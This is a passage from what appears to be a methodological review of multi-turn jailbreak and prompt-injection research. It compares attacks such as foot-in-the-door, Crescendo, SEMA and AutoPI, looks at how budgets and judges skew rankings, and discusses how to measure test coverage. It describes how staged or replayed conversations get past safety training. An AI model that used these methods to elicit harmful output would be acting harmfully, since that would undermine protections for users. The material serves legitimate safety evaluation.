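Li and colleagues tested the two hypotheses on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, with a limit of ten turns. Their staged attack was foot-in-the-door (FITD), which opens with harmless questions on a related topic and gradually makes them more sensitive. In the persistence condition, the attacker repeated the harmful request up to ten times with small changes in wording, apparently within one conversation. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if any reply scored at least 4.

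| Target | Direct request | Persistence | Staged conversation | Ceiling for ten fresh direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Persistence added 2 to 6 points to the direct rate, and staging added 39 to 62. This is good evidence that a long conversation is not enough by itself.

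It is much weaker evidence that the staged attack beats repeated attempts. The last column is the calculated success rate for ten direct requests, each in a new conversation, assuming that the tries are independent and every goal is equally hard. Real goals differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. If GPT-4o always answered the same 12 requests and never the other 88, the rate would stay at 12%. The true rate for GPT-4o could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 72%, a range that includes the staged attack's 71%.

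The persistence result doesn't narrow the range much, because it could be so low for either of two reasons. The same goals may fail every time, or each refusal in the transcript may make the next one more likely. *Reject, Remember, Retry* gives some support to the second reason, since its attacker did better when the program removed failed turns from the target's context. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests to Llama 2 7B, fresh attempts also produced real violations where a single try had produced none. Results from an attacker who keeps arguing in one conversation are therefore a poor guide to how well an attacker who starts again would do.

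### The order of the messages

In a second test, Li and colleagues keep the number of messages fixed and change only what comes before the final request. Each attack is a series of auxiliary questions, each labelled by harmfulness, followed by one of 50 requests from AdvBench. The questions either rise in harmfulness, stay mild, or come in random order.

| Target | Rising | Mild throughout | Random order |
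|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |

Li and colleagues describe the rising order as the strongest on every model, but it ties with mild questions on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. On Qwen2, the three orders are within three goals of each other. The evidence for escalation is clearest on Llama 3, where the rising order leads by at least 34 percentage points. On Gemma 2, it leads mild questions by 24 points but random order by only 6, or three goals out of 50.

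So the order matters, but in different ways for different models. On the Vicuna models, mild preparation was enough and a random order ruined the attack, while on Llama 3 neither alternative came close. All seven models are open and date from 2023 and 2024. Several were so easy to attack that a better plan could show almost no advantage.

A follow-up test kept the starting and final levels of harmfulness fixed and varied how quickly the attack moved between them. Even steps did best on average, with a final ASR of 90%, but the best pattern differed between models. On Llama 3, the ASR ranged from 20% to 96% across seven patterns. The most successful pattern there took 130 messages in total and the least successful took 625, presumably because an attack that keeps failing keeps sending messages. The better pattern therefore didn't succeed by sending more messages.

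Li and colleagues also tested the components of ActorAttack, which approaches a goal through several related people or things and builds a chain of reasoning for each. Using more of these approaches raised the ASR, with smaller gains each time, and removing the reasoning chains lowered it substantially. Each extra approach is another attempt, so only the drop from removing the chains is direct evidence about the effect of organization.

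### What budgets and judges do to a ranking

If attempts matter, published rankings of attacks may partly be rankings of budgets. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, rebuilt five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts and ran them on 159 HarmBench goals. Besides FITD and X-Teaming, they used three other attacks:

- Crescendo, which escalates gradually and builds on the target's replies;
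- Chain of Attack, which plans a sequence of messages and backtracks when it stalls;
- ActorBreaker, a later name for ActorAttack.

Each attack first ran with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. It then ran in a limited condition, with at most ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn, and no restarts after a failure.

On GPT-5, the smaller budget cut Chain of Attack from 81.1% to 45.9%, X-Teaming from 56.6% to 31.8% and ActorBreaker from 35.2% to 15.1%. FITD lost only 5.7 points. Crescendo hardly changed on GPT-5 and gained 5 points on GPT-4o with the smaller budget, so differences of that size between runs probably mean little.

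The extra attempts raised the success rate less than the independence formula predicts. Five independent attempts at X-Teaming's limited-budget success rate of 31.8% would give a combined rate of 85%, but X-Teaming reached only 56.6% with five times the budget, evidently because some goals are much harder than others.

Changing the judge had an even larger effect on some attacks. Zhang and colleagues took the results with the original budgets and counted a success only if three judges agreed. On GPT-4o, FITD's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% and Chain of Attack's from 92.5% to 49.1%, while Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. The table shows the results with both the smaller budget and the three judges.

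| Attack | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, controlled | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |

Crescendo moves from fourth place to first on GPT-4o, and from last to second on GPT-5. The controlled figures may be too low, because a mistake by one judge is enough to reject a real violation, but the change in ranking is large enough to matter.

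These results don't show that planning is useless, because the benchmark only compares plans with other plans. All five attacks are multi-turn, and no attacker simply makes the direct request ten times. The results are compatible with Li and colleagues' organization hypothesis, because a good plan can make each attempt more likely to work and an attacker can still gain by making more attempts.

Studies conflict, however, on how well FITD works. Li and colleagues measured a 71% success rate on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues got 79.3% with FITD's own judge and ten exchanges, and 17.6% when the other two judges had to agree. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 18.2% on GPT-4.1-mini, using HarmBench's classifier and counting only the last reply. The gap is just as wide on smaller open models. Li and colleagues got 96% on Llama 3, while Zhang and colleagues got 22.6% on Llama 3 8B and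 *SEMA* reports 23.9% on Llama 3.1 8B.

The judges probably explain most of this. Li and colleagues used one judge for all three conditions, so a generally lenient judge wouldn't by itself favour staging. But staged conversations produce many relevant, partly helpful replies where blunt requests produce refusals, and a lenient judge can more easily mistake those replies for violations. If the true rate for staged conversations on GPT-4o were near 18%, it would be no higher than the 18% reported for persistence, though a stricter judge might lower that figure too. The size of the 59-point gain over a direct request is therefore doubtful.

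### Which parts of an attack matter

Zhang and colleagues next swapped parts between attacks while keeping the budget and judges fixed. Starting from Crescendo, they replaced the part that writes messages, then the part that repairs failed messages, then the part that decides whether to continue, retry or start again. Replacing the part that writes messages lowered the attack success rate most, and replacing the other two had moderate effects.

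The two strongest writers, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, compose each message after reading the target's replies, while the other three prepare their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reacting to the replies may explain why those two are stronger, which would favour closed-loop planning. But the writers also differ in their instructions, so the swap doesn't show whether reacting to the replies is the cause.

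One attack combines Crescendo's writer with X-Teaming's repair and control. Under a controlled budget and with a single judge, it beat both on 19 of 21 targets, and on several it beat Crescendo by more than 20 points. Because it shares a writer with Crescendo, the gain over Crescendo comes from deciding better when to repair a message or abandon a conversation. This is some of the better evidence that planning adds something at a fixed budget.

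Having many explicit strategies mattered less. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of varying an attack over repeated runs, both with X-Teaming's repair and control. One used a different prewritten strategy each time, as X-Teaming does. The other kept Crescendo's single strategy and relied on random sampling, with the attacker model's temperature (a setting for randomness) raised to 1.2. The single strategy reached a high ASR within the first few runs. Using different strategies took more runs to reach about the same level.

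This result is not very surprising, because two conversations that use the same strategy can diverge widely. A small difference in the first message can change the target's reply, and the attacker writes its next message in response to that reply. X-Teaming's diversity score is lower for messages than for plans, which suggests that different strategies can also produce similar messages. Many runs can therefore replace a list of strategies. But every run was still an adaptive conversation, so the result doesn't show that many direct requests could replace Crescendo.

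### Repeating a finished script

*MultiBreak* provides a simpler case because its attacks are fixed scripts of two to six messages. Each extra attempt reruns the same script on a target that samples its replies. On Llama 3.1 8B, where LlamaGuard's labels matched human labels well, the attack success rate rose from 68.2% with one attempt to 91.3% with five and 93.8% with ten. For RedQueen, an older set built from templates, it rose from 7.0% to 21.2% and 33.6% with the same numbers of attempts.

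A single run of a *MultiBreak* script thus did twice as well as ten runs of a RedQueen one, though the comparison is loose because the two sets contain different harmful requests. *MultiBreak* also kept only scripts that had already worked well on a group of models, so its "single" attempt comes after a search that discarded the failures. A tester who already has the scripts can reasonably ignore that search, but someone asking whether organizing an attack works better than repeating it has to count the attempts made during the search.

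*MultiBreak* also reports that the advantage of multi-turn scripts over single-turn attacks grows with the number of turns. But each kind of attack gets one attempt, so the longest scripts send six messages while a single-turn attack sends one. A single-turn attack that works 20% of the time could reach 74% in six independent tries. The reported gap may well remain when both kinds of attack send the same number of messages, but this comparison can't show that.

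### Plans written in advance

The strongest challenge to closed-loop planning comes from SEMA, the attacker that *MJ* used as its main comparison. SEMA writes all its messages before the conversation begins and sends them in order, whatever the target replies. Feng and colleagues say this open-loop design lets the attacker search only over its own messages, rather than over every combination of messages and replies, and prevents a harmless early reply from leading it off the subject.

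SEMA does learn from replies during training. Feng and colleagues run each plan on a training target, Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiments, and have another model score the last reply. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward is

R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail),

where alignment measures how well the reply matches the original goal, and all three scores lie between 0 and 1. A reply with risk and detail of 0.9 earns 0.9 if it fully matches the goal, but only 0.18 if its alignment is 0.2. In a test with smaller models, leaving out the alignment score lowered the average ASR from 67.5% to 50.4%. When the reward was simply the absence of a refusal, the attacker learned to ask harmless questions. The target never refused them, and the ASR was zero.

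With one attempt per HarmBench goal, SEMA's attack success rate averaged 75.0% across three targets, compared with 40.9% for Crescendo and 37.3% for X-Teaming. This gap doesn't show that reacting to the target is a handicap, because the comparison has two problems.

Crescendo adapted its messages to GPT-4.1-mini, and X-Teaming adapted its to GPT-4o. On other targets, Feng and colleagues were in effect testing scripts written for a different model. But even on GPT-4.1-mini, Crescendo scored 47.8%, far below SEMA's 79.8%.

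The other problem is that Crescendo and X-Teaming use general-purpose models with instructions, whereas SEMA's attacker learned by trial and error. Feng and colleagues built two versions that learned from a fixed set of examples, and these averaged 24.6% and 26.8%, well below Crescendo. SEMA's advantage therefore seems to come from how it learned to write plans. The open-loop format may have made that learning easier, but it doesn't produce good attacks by itself.

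The advantage is also smaller on a harder target. On GPT-OSS-20B, SEMA scored 39.0% and Crescendo's scripts scored 35.2% with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, but both scored 15.1% with another judge.

Attackers that react to the target's replies do better in comparisons where the attackers differ in fewer other ways. *MJ*'s trained attacker, which reads the conversation as it goes, kept a small lead over SEMA when both used Qwen2.5 base models. The two systems use different rewards, so reading the replies may explain only part of that lead.

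Li and colleagues report a larger effect from untrained attackers. They built three versions of X-Teaming with the same limit of seven turns and the same number of retries. The first follows one fixed plan. The second uses a simple rule to choose from a pool of plans, usually picking the one with the best scores so far. The third uses a language model to decide what to do based on the whole conversation.

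| Target | One fixed plan | Rule choosing from a pool | Language model choosing from a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

The last step is the most informative because the versions before and after it both have a pool of plans. It adds 10 to 18 points on every target. Li and colleagues caution that each step changes several things together, so they can't attribute the gain to any one change. The results are compatible with SEMA's, because training can make a fixed plan better than an untrained attacker's improvisation, and reacting to replies helps when the attackers are otherwise similar.

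SEMA also allows a rough comparison with repeated single-turn attacks. On GPT-4.1-mini, Jailbreak-R1, a trained single-turn attacker, succeeded on 15.1% of HarmBench goals with one attempt and 93.5% with 50. SEMA succeeded on 79.8% with one attempt and 96.8% with five. If a SEMA plan takes seven messages, one plan should be compared with seven single-turn attempts, which could succeed on at most 68% of goals (1 − 0.849⁷), less than SEMA's 79.8%. But five such plans would take 35 messages, and Jailbreak-R1 came within about three points of their success rate with 50.

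On this target, planning saved many messages but reached few goals that repeated attempts couldn't. The two attackers also had different training and base models, which may explain some of the saving.

Feng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter attacker with limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 turns. Its ASR rose up to seven turns and fell at ten, perhaps because such a small model can't reliably write a good ten-turn plan. The total length of its messages followed the same pattern, and they suggest that length itself may help. Because ASR and length rose and fell together, this experiment can't separate the effect of a plan's organization from the effect of more text.

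### Finding an attack and repeating it

A successful five-turn conversation may contain turns that the final violation didn't need. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, test this by replaying only the end of a conversation. They take the attacker's last k messages, send them unchanged in a new conversation, and let the target write new replies. The effective horizon at turn j is the smallest k that recovers the original progress:

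H = min { k : score after replaying the last k messages ≥ score at turn j − ε },

where ε is a small tolerance. If the last two messages of a five-turn attack are enough, H is 2 and the ratio H/j is 0.4. If no replay reaches the score, H is undefined.

Wei and colleagues ran X-Teaming against Llama 3.3 70B on 1,500 harmful requests and obtained 111 successful five-turn attacks. The average ratio of messages needed to messages sent was 0.512, or about two and a half messages out of five. In a smaller run of two-turn attacks, the average was 0.73. Because a two-turn attack needs either one message or both (a ratio of 0.5 or 1), this average means that the last message alone was enough in about 54% of cases. TROJail, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, gave similar results against Llama 3.1 8B.

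Chance alone could produce a ratio near one half, so such a ratio doesn't show that half of the conversation matters. Suppose the earlier messages made no difference, and every replay, long or short, had a 20% chance of reaching the original score. The search for the shortest successful replay would give k = 1 in 20% of cases, k = 2 in 16%, and so on. No replay would recover a third of the attacks, and the average ratio for the rest would be 0.51. Several replays of each length would show whether longer ones succeed more often. Wei and colleagues mention repeated replays as a way to get more robust estimates.

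Many successful attacks contain messages that can be left out when the attack is repeated. This doesn't contradict the evidence for staging, because the effective horizon measures only what it takes to repeat an attack. The attacker may have needed the early turns to learn what the target would discuss and what it refused, and so to write the later messages that work without them. Even an attacker who wants the violation only once has to do the whole search, but anyone who reuses the result needs to send only the last few messages.

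A tester's count of turns can therefore measure either how many turns it took to find a vulnerability or how many it takes to reproduce it. A vulnerability that took 300 messages to find might take two to reproduce, so a long search doesn't mean the flaw is hard to exploit. Testers also can't infer from a two-message replay how many messages a new attacker would need to find the flaw.

Wei and colleagues also used shortened histories to continue failed attacks. After five unsuccessful turns, the attacker got five more from one of three starting points: the full conversation, the conversation up to and including its highest-scoring turn, or that turn with only the messages in its effective horizon. The extra turns raised X-Teaming's ASR by an average of 8.8, 10.5 and 17.4 points, respectively, across six targets. On GPT-5.6 Luna, it rose from 13.8% to 22.0%, 25.1% and 33.9%.

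The better results with shorter context are further evidence against accumulation. But the budgets aren't equal, because finding the effective horizon requires replays. Testing every length from one to five uses 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 extra messages, three times the five turns the attacker gets afterwards. Wei and colleagues present the method as a way to choose context, not to save queries. Some of the gain could come from fresh sampling, since each replay is a new attempt to reach a good position.

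In these runs, X-Teaming succeeded within five turns on 80.5% of goals against Llama 3.3 70B, which Li and colleagues used in their ablations, but on only 13.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna and 23.9% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The size of any benefit from staging could therefore be quite different against models like the last two from what older results show.

The clearest sign that early messages help with discovery comes from training. TROJail gives every message credit for the final outcome. Wei and colleagues multiplied this credit by a factor β for messages before the effective horizon and left the rest unchanged. With β = 0, the ASR over three attempts rose in five of nine combinations of target and benchmark and fell in the other four. With β between 0.1 and 0.3, it rose in all nine, by 6.9 points on average. (They chose the best value for each target on HarmBench, which is also one of the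 three benchmarks, so the average is probably a little generous.)

*MJ* appears to show the opposite, because its attacker improved on most targets when early messages got more credit for later rewards. Both results are consistent with early messages deserving some credit, since removing it entirely was usually worse than keeping part. They differ on how much. On Llama 3.1 8B, *MJ*'s attacker did better with full weight on future rewards than with half, while Wei and colleagues got better results after cutting the early credit by at least 70%. *MJ* gives rewards at every turn and counts only those still to come, while TROJail spreads one final outcome over the whole conversation, so the two weights don't measure quite the same thing. Training one attacker under both schemes, with the same number of messages, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

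## What coverage means and how it is measured

Success rates and message counts show how well an attacker works, but not how many kinds of attack it tried. An attacker could reach a 100% attack success rate (ASR) with one trick that works on every goal, while the target has fifty other weaknesses that nobody looked for. Coverage is the share of a stated space that a test has tried:

coverage = total weight of the units tried / total weight of all units in the space.

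A unit can be a category of attack, a choice of action in some state, or a possible reply. If all units weigh the same, coverage is the share of units tried, such as 6 out of 24. The tester has to choose the space of units, their weights and the rule for when a unit counts as tried. Changing any of these changes what coverage measures, even if the test stays the same.

### How coverage differs from success and diversity

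The attack success rate (ASR) counts the goals an attacker achieves, so it can rise without the attacker using any new methods. Diversity measures how much the attacks differ from one another, without comparing them with a list of possible attacks to see which are missing.

Suppose a list has 34 techniques and two attackers have 100 successes each. Attacker A uses one technique 67 times and each of the other 33 once, so it covers the whole list. Attacker B spreads its successes evenly over four techniques and covers 12% of the list. If diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen successes use different techniques, A scores 55% and B scores 76%, so B counts as more diverse even though it never used 30 of the techniques.

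### A grid for benchmarks

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, measured how much of the known attack space public benchmarks cover. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers, merged the duplicates into 2,521 groups, and sorted these into a taxonomy of 507 attack types. They then placed every type on a grid. The four rows are the attacker's aims: getting harmful output, hijacking an agent's tools, extracting private information and disrupting the service. The six columns are kinds of technique, each defined by the defence it gets around. For example, obfuscation gets around input filters, and persuasion gets around safety training.

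HarmBench's 18 attack methods fall into four cells, all in the row for harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Iyer and colleagues write that the three benchmarks have no overlapping cells, but in their own grid InjecAgent and AgentDojo fall into the same two cells, neither of which HarmBench covers.

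The combined coverage of the three benchmarks depends on what one counts. Iyer and colleagues give the two cell counts below and put coverage of attack types at about 80%. The other figures can be calculated from their grid.

| What counts as a unit | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Cells, leaving out partial coverage | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Attack types in covered cells | 409 of 507 | 81% |
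| Attack types, leaving out partial coverage | 278 of 507 | 55% |
| Attacker's aims (rows) | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Techniques (columns) | 5 of 6 | 83% |

Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells rather than attack types, because the number of attack types in a cell reflects how much researchers have studied it. But this gives the cell with 125 kinds of obfuscation attack the same weight as a cell with one, and neither count measures how likely or how harmful an attack is. For someone who tests only for jailbreaks, the most relevant cells are arguably the six in the row for harmful output, and HarmBench covers four of them.

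The gaps are more robust than the percentages. None of the three benchmarks tests service disruption or attacks on the model's internals, and three more that Iyer and colleagues checked (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) cover no additional cells. Published attacks exist in those areas, including one that made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens.

None of the 507 attack types falls into the grid's cell for hidden instructions that make an agent leak information, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for such attacks. Iyer and colleagues attribute this gap to the set of papers they searched. A taxonomy can therefore miss attacks that other researchers already test for, as well as those that nobody has invented yet.

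### Counting the techniques that work

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, measure the coverage of attackers instead of benchmarks. Their program, AutoPI, attacks agents by prompt injection. It uses a taxonomy of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, which sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. For each scenario, meaning a user's task paired with an attacker's goal, AutoPI can do three things:

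1. It tries a fixed starting text, called the seed.
2. It sweeps the taxonomy, with an attacker model writing one injection for each sub-technique.
3. It rewrites texts that failed, using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong.

By default AutoPI stops at the first success in each scenario. Coverage is then the share of techniques (or classes, or sub-techniques) with at least one success anywhere in the benchmark.

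Damianakis and Psounis ran two versions of the search on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. Rewriting only the seed broke 67.0% of the scenarios, using 20 of the 34 techniques. Sweeping the taxonomy and then rewriting the failures broke 42.9%, but used 31 techniques. A tester who looked only at the attack success rate (ASR) would choose to rewrite the seed and miss at least 11 techniques that also work.

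This kind of coverage is the share of techniques that succeeded, not the share tried. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust target, the full sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios and covered 9 of the 34 techniques, under a stricter rule for labelling them. In the other 91 scenarios it went through nearly the whole list without success. Coverage fell mainly because the target resisted more, and it would be zero against a target that resisted everything, however thorough the test. Reporting both the attempts and the successes for each technique would be more useful for a safety test.

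Counting attempts by technique is also difficult, because the attacker model sometimes writes something other than what it was asked for. When the sweep broke a scenario on Qwen3.6-35B, the successful text contained the intended sub-technique only 73% of the time. A log of instructions can therefore overstate what the test covered.

Coverage also grows with the number of successes, because each one is another chance to see a rare technique. With 98 successes drawn from each attacker, the full sweep covers 22.9 techniques on average, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner, the best of three rival attackers. With all their successes included, the sweep covers 31 and PIMiner covers 22. The sweep's lead therefore comes largely from techniques that succeed only occasionally.

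The sweep has an advantage in this comparison because the same taxonomy is used to guide its attacks and to score them. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this by measuring how far apart the successful texts are in meaning, without using the taxonomy. Over all scenarios, the sweep and PIMiner were about equal when one language model did the measuring, and PIMiner led when another did. The sweep led with both models on the scenarios that the seed alone couldn't break. It probably finds more varied attacks in harder cases, but its lead of 31 to 22 depends partly on how variety is measured.

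### What one attempt leaves untested

The main objection to counting categories is that one attempt can make a whole category count as covered. In the benchmark audit, a cell has partial coverage if a benchmark includes one method from it, and full coverage if it includes five. The cell for harmful output by obfuscation holds 125 attack types, so a benchmark could get full coverage by including 4% of them. Individual types can be broad too. The type for altered images contains 126 published attacks.

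A failed attempt is also weak evidence that a technique doesn't work. If a technique succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

That is 59 attempts for p = 5% and 299 for p = 1%. Testing all 34 techniques this thoroughly on one goal would take about 2,000 attempts for p = 5% and 10,200 for p = 1%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which deals with machine learning systems more generally, proposes a stricter rule that counts a state as supported only if it has a minimum number of examples. This rule would also work for cells in a taxonomy.

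Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker's general search in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. The model resisted in only 36% when the attacker had to concentrate on one technique, so the general search had evidently not exhausted that technique.

Leaving a class of techniques out of a test can make the target look safer but not less safe. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the target resists an attacker limited to class c. The lowest R(c) among the tested classes can't be lower than the lowest among all classes. An attacker who can switch between classes may succeed more often than one limited to any single class. If one class breaks half of the scenarios and another breaks the other half, the target resists each class in half of the scenarios, but an attacker who can use both breaks all of them.

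Coverage measured against a taxonomy leaves out techniques that nobody has listed. If researchers added ten new techniques to AutoPI's list, the sweep's coverage would drop from 31 of 34 (91%) to 31 of 44 (70%), even if the test and the target stayed the same. Coverage figures from different versions of a taxonomy are therefore not comparable.

### Counting choices in the toy model

The toy model is small enough for a tester to count every choice. It has two live states, "ordinary" and "engaged", and in each the attacker can ask directly or ask a related question. That makes four choices, including one the earlier table left out, which is asking another related question from "engaged". A tester who only asks directly in new conversations covers one of the four, or 25%, and reports a 2% failure rate for the target. That figure is correct for that choice, and 10,000 more direct requests in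 new conversations would make it more precise, but the tester still wouldn't learn that the same request succeeds 20% of the time from "engaged".

The same test covers half of the live states and half of the actions. Weighted by use, its coverage would be 90% if 90% of real messages were direct requests in new conversations. That might be the right figure for estimating how often ordinary users receive harmful replies, but an attacker can choose from the untested 10% every time.

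Covering all four choices would let a tester predict the results of plans that nobody has run. The chance of reaching "engaged" (0.6) and the chance that a direct request succeeds from there (0.2) can be measured in separate conversations, and multiplying them gives the two-step plan's 12% chance of success. This works only if the states have the Markov property, so a label that merges easy and hard transcripts would make the prediction unreliable.

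This kind of count doesn't work for real transcripts. Even if we ignore the target's replies, there are so many possible five-message attacks that any feasible test covers practically 0% of them, so the fraction is about the same for a careful test as for a careless one.

The tester has to merge transcripts into a manageable number of states, and the merging rule determines the denominator of the coverage figure. Suppose an attacker has ten tactics and five turns, and the tester sorts each reply into one of three types. If a state records every tactic and reply type so far, there are 837,931 possible states and about 8.4 million choices of tactic. If it records only the turn number and the latest reply type, there are 13 states and 130 choices. A thousand five-turn conversations contain 5,000 choices, which could cover at most 0.06% of the larger space but all of the smaller one.

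### Searching all replies above a stated likelihood

A tester can also fix one prompt and ask how many of the possible replies a search has examined. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) defines the jailbreak oracle problem in this setting. The problem is to determine, for a given model, prompt, token-sampling method and judge, whether there is a reply that the judge counts as a violation and that the model would produce with at least a stated probability.

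A fixed threshold wouldn't work, because every additional token makes a reply less probable. Lin and colleagues therefore use a threshold that changes with the length n:

τ(n) = ε × L(n),

where L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of a typical reply and ε is a number the tester chooses. If a typical 20-token opening has a probability of 10⁻³, setting ε = 10⁻⁴ gives a threshold of 10⁻⁷ for a 20-token reply.

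With ten possible tokens at each step, there are 10²⁰ such replies, far too many to check one by one. The team's program, Boa, decides which to examine first:

1. It samples ten complete replies in the ordinary way and stops if one is a violation above the threshold.
2. If none is, it builds a tree of partial replies and drops any branch whose probability falls below the threshold.
3. It scores each partial reply by writing several continuations and averaging a judge's ratings of them.
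4. It extends the partial reply with the best score, and repeats until it finds a violation, runs out of branches or runs out of time.

Safety-trained models tend to put most of the probability on refusals in the first few tokens. Boa therefore samples the first 20 tokens of each test continuation with equal probability from all eligible tokens, and samples the rest according to the model's own probabilities.

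Lin and colleagues ran Boa on 128 harmful prompts and eight open models, with ten minutes per prompt and ε = 10⁻⁴. On Vicuna 7B, Boa found violations for 95.3% of the prompts, compared with 91.4% for ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens. The corresponding figures were 24.2% and 11.7% on Llama 3.1 8B, and 7.0% and 3.9% on Llama 2 7B. Across the eight models, Boa found violations for 3 to 16 more prompts than sampling did. The guided search clearly helps on some models, but on others repeated sampling could also find most of what it finds.

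Changing the sampling method changes the set of possible replies. By default, Llama 3.1 8B samples from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%, which may be a single token if its probability is high enough. When the model sampled from a fixed number of tokens at every step, even just five, Boa found violations for more than 90% of the prompts. Testing the default setting therefore covers very little of what the same model can produce under another setting.

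### Why a "no" is not a proof

A violation is proof that one exists, provided the judge is right. The absence of one can mean either that Boa examined everything above the threshold or that it ran out of time. The figures that Lin and colleagues report for the two Llama 3.1 models imply these results:

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a violation | 31 prompts | 17 prompts |
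| Ran out of time | 89 prompts | 53 prompts |
| Finished without finding one | 8 prompts | 58 prompts |

Boa found no violation for 97 prompts on the smaller model, but it completed the search for only 8 of them. Within ten minutes, it searched about 23 tokens deep on the 8B model and 17 on the 70B model, roughly the length of a refusal. Models sometimes refuse first and comply later, so a search that stops there can miss the violation.

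Even a completed search covers only one prompt, one sampling method and one threshold, and its result depends on the judge. In a separate test on Llama 2, the discovery rate varied from 35% to 70% with the choice of judge. Lin and colleagues chose the judge with the highest rate, but a judge that wrongly flags harmless replies would also raise the rate.

Even with a perfect judge, the threshold applies to single replies, not to the total chance of a violation. In the example with a threshold of 10⁻⁷, a million violating replies with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸ each would all be too unlikely to count, but together they would produce a violation 5% of the time. Lin and colleagues describe ε = 10⁻⁴ as matching jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 replies. Under their definition, a single reply at the threshold is rarer, because ε multiplies a probability below 1.

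Adding up the probabilities of the replies examined would give a stronger guarantee. If a tester had examined replies with a total probability of 0.97 and found them all acceptable, the chance of a violation on that prompt would be at most 3%. This is rarely practical for long replies, because each one has so little probability. Lin and colleagues call Boa a tool for finding faults rather than for proving safety, and it handles only single-turn attacks.

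### No violations in 300 trials

A tester can use statistics to bound the probability of a violation without listing the space. Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and sees no violation. If the true probability were 1%, this would happen 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% of the time. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 1%. For n trials without a violation, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

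A bound of 1% per trial isn't very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing that this chance is below 1% would take about 30,000 trials without a violation. The bound also assumes that the judge catches every violation. If it misses a quarter of them, 300 clean trials support a bound of only about 1.3%.

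The bound applies only to the mixture of trials that the tester ran. In the toy model, no number of direct requests in new conversations can put a bound on the model's behavior in the "engaged" state.

### Kinds seen only once

Once a test has found some violations, the tester may want to know how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate answers this with a simple fraction:

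chance that the next kind is new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of observations.

If 200 successful attacks include 30 strategies that appear once each, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%. This is because, if we put the 200 attacks in random order, the last one uses a strategy not found in the other 199 exactly when that strategy appears only once, which happens 15% of the time.

Coverage in this sense is 85%, measured by probability rather than by the number of strategies. The missing 15% could be three fairly common strategies or thousands of rare ones.

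The estimate is also rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee, from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz, that for N independent observations the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − γ. For N = 200 and 95% confidence, this is 0.36, so the guarantee allows a true value anywhere from 0 to 51%. The actual error is usually smaller, but guaranteeing a margin of five points would take about 10,300 successes.

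The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping texts by wording counts paraphrases as separate kinds, which raises the number of kinds seen only once and so raises the estimate. Grouping by name has a similar problem, since Iyer and colleagues found a single well-known attack under 29 different names. But with categories as broad as AutoPI's six classes, a tester would soon see every class several times, and the estimate would be zero.

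### From software bugs to new kinds of failure

Software testers have used the Good-Turing estimate for years. *STADS* (2018) treats testing as a search for new species and uses the estimate for the chance that the next test input finds one. The inverse of that chance is the expected number of inputs needed to find a new species, which is about seven if the chance is 15%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if a testing campaign has found no errors, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one.

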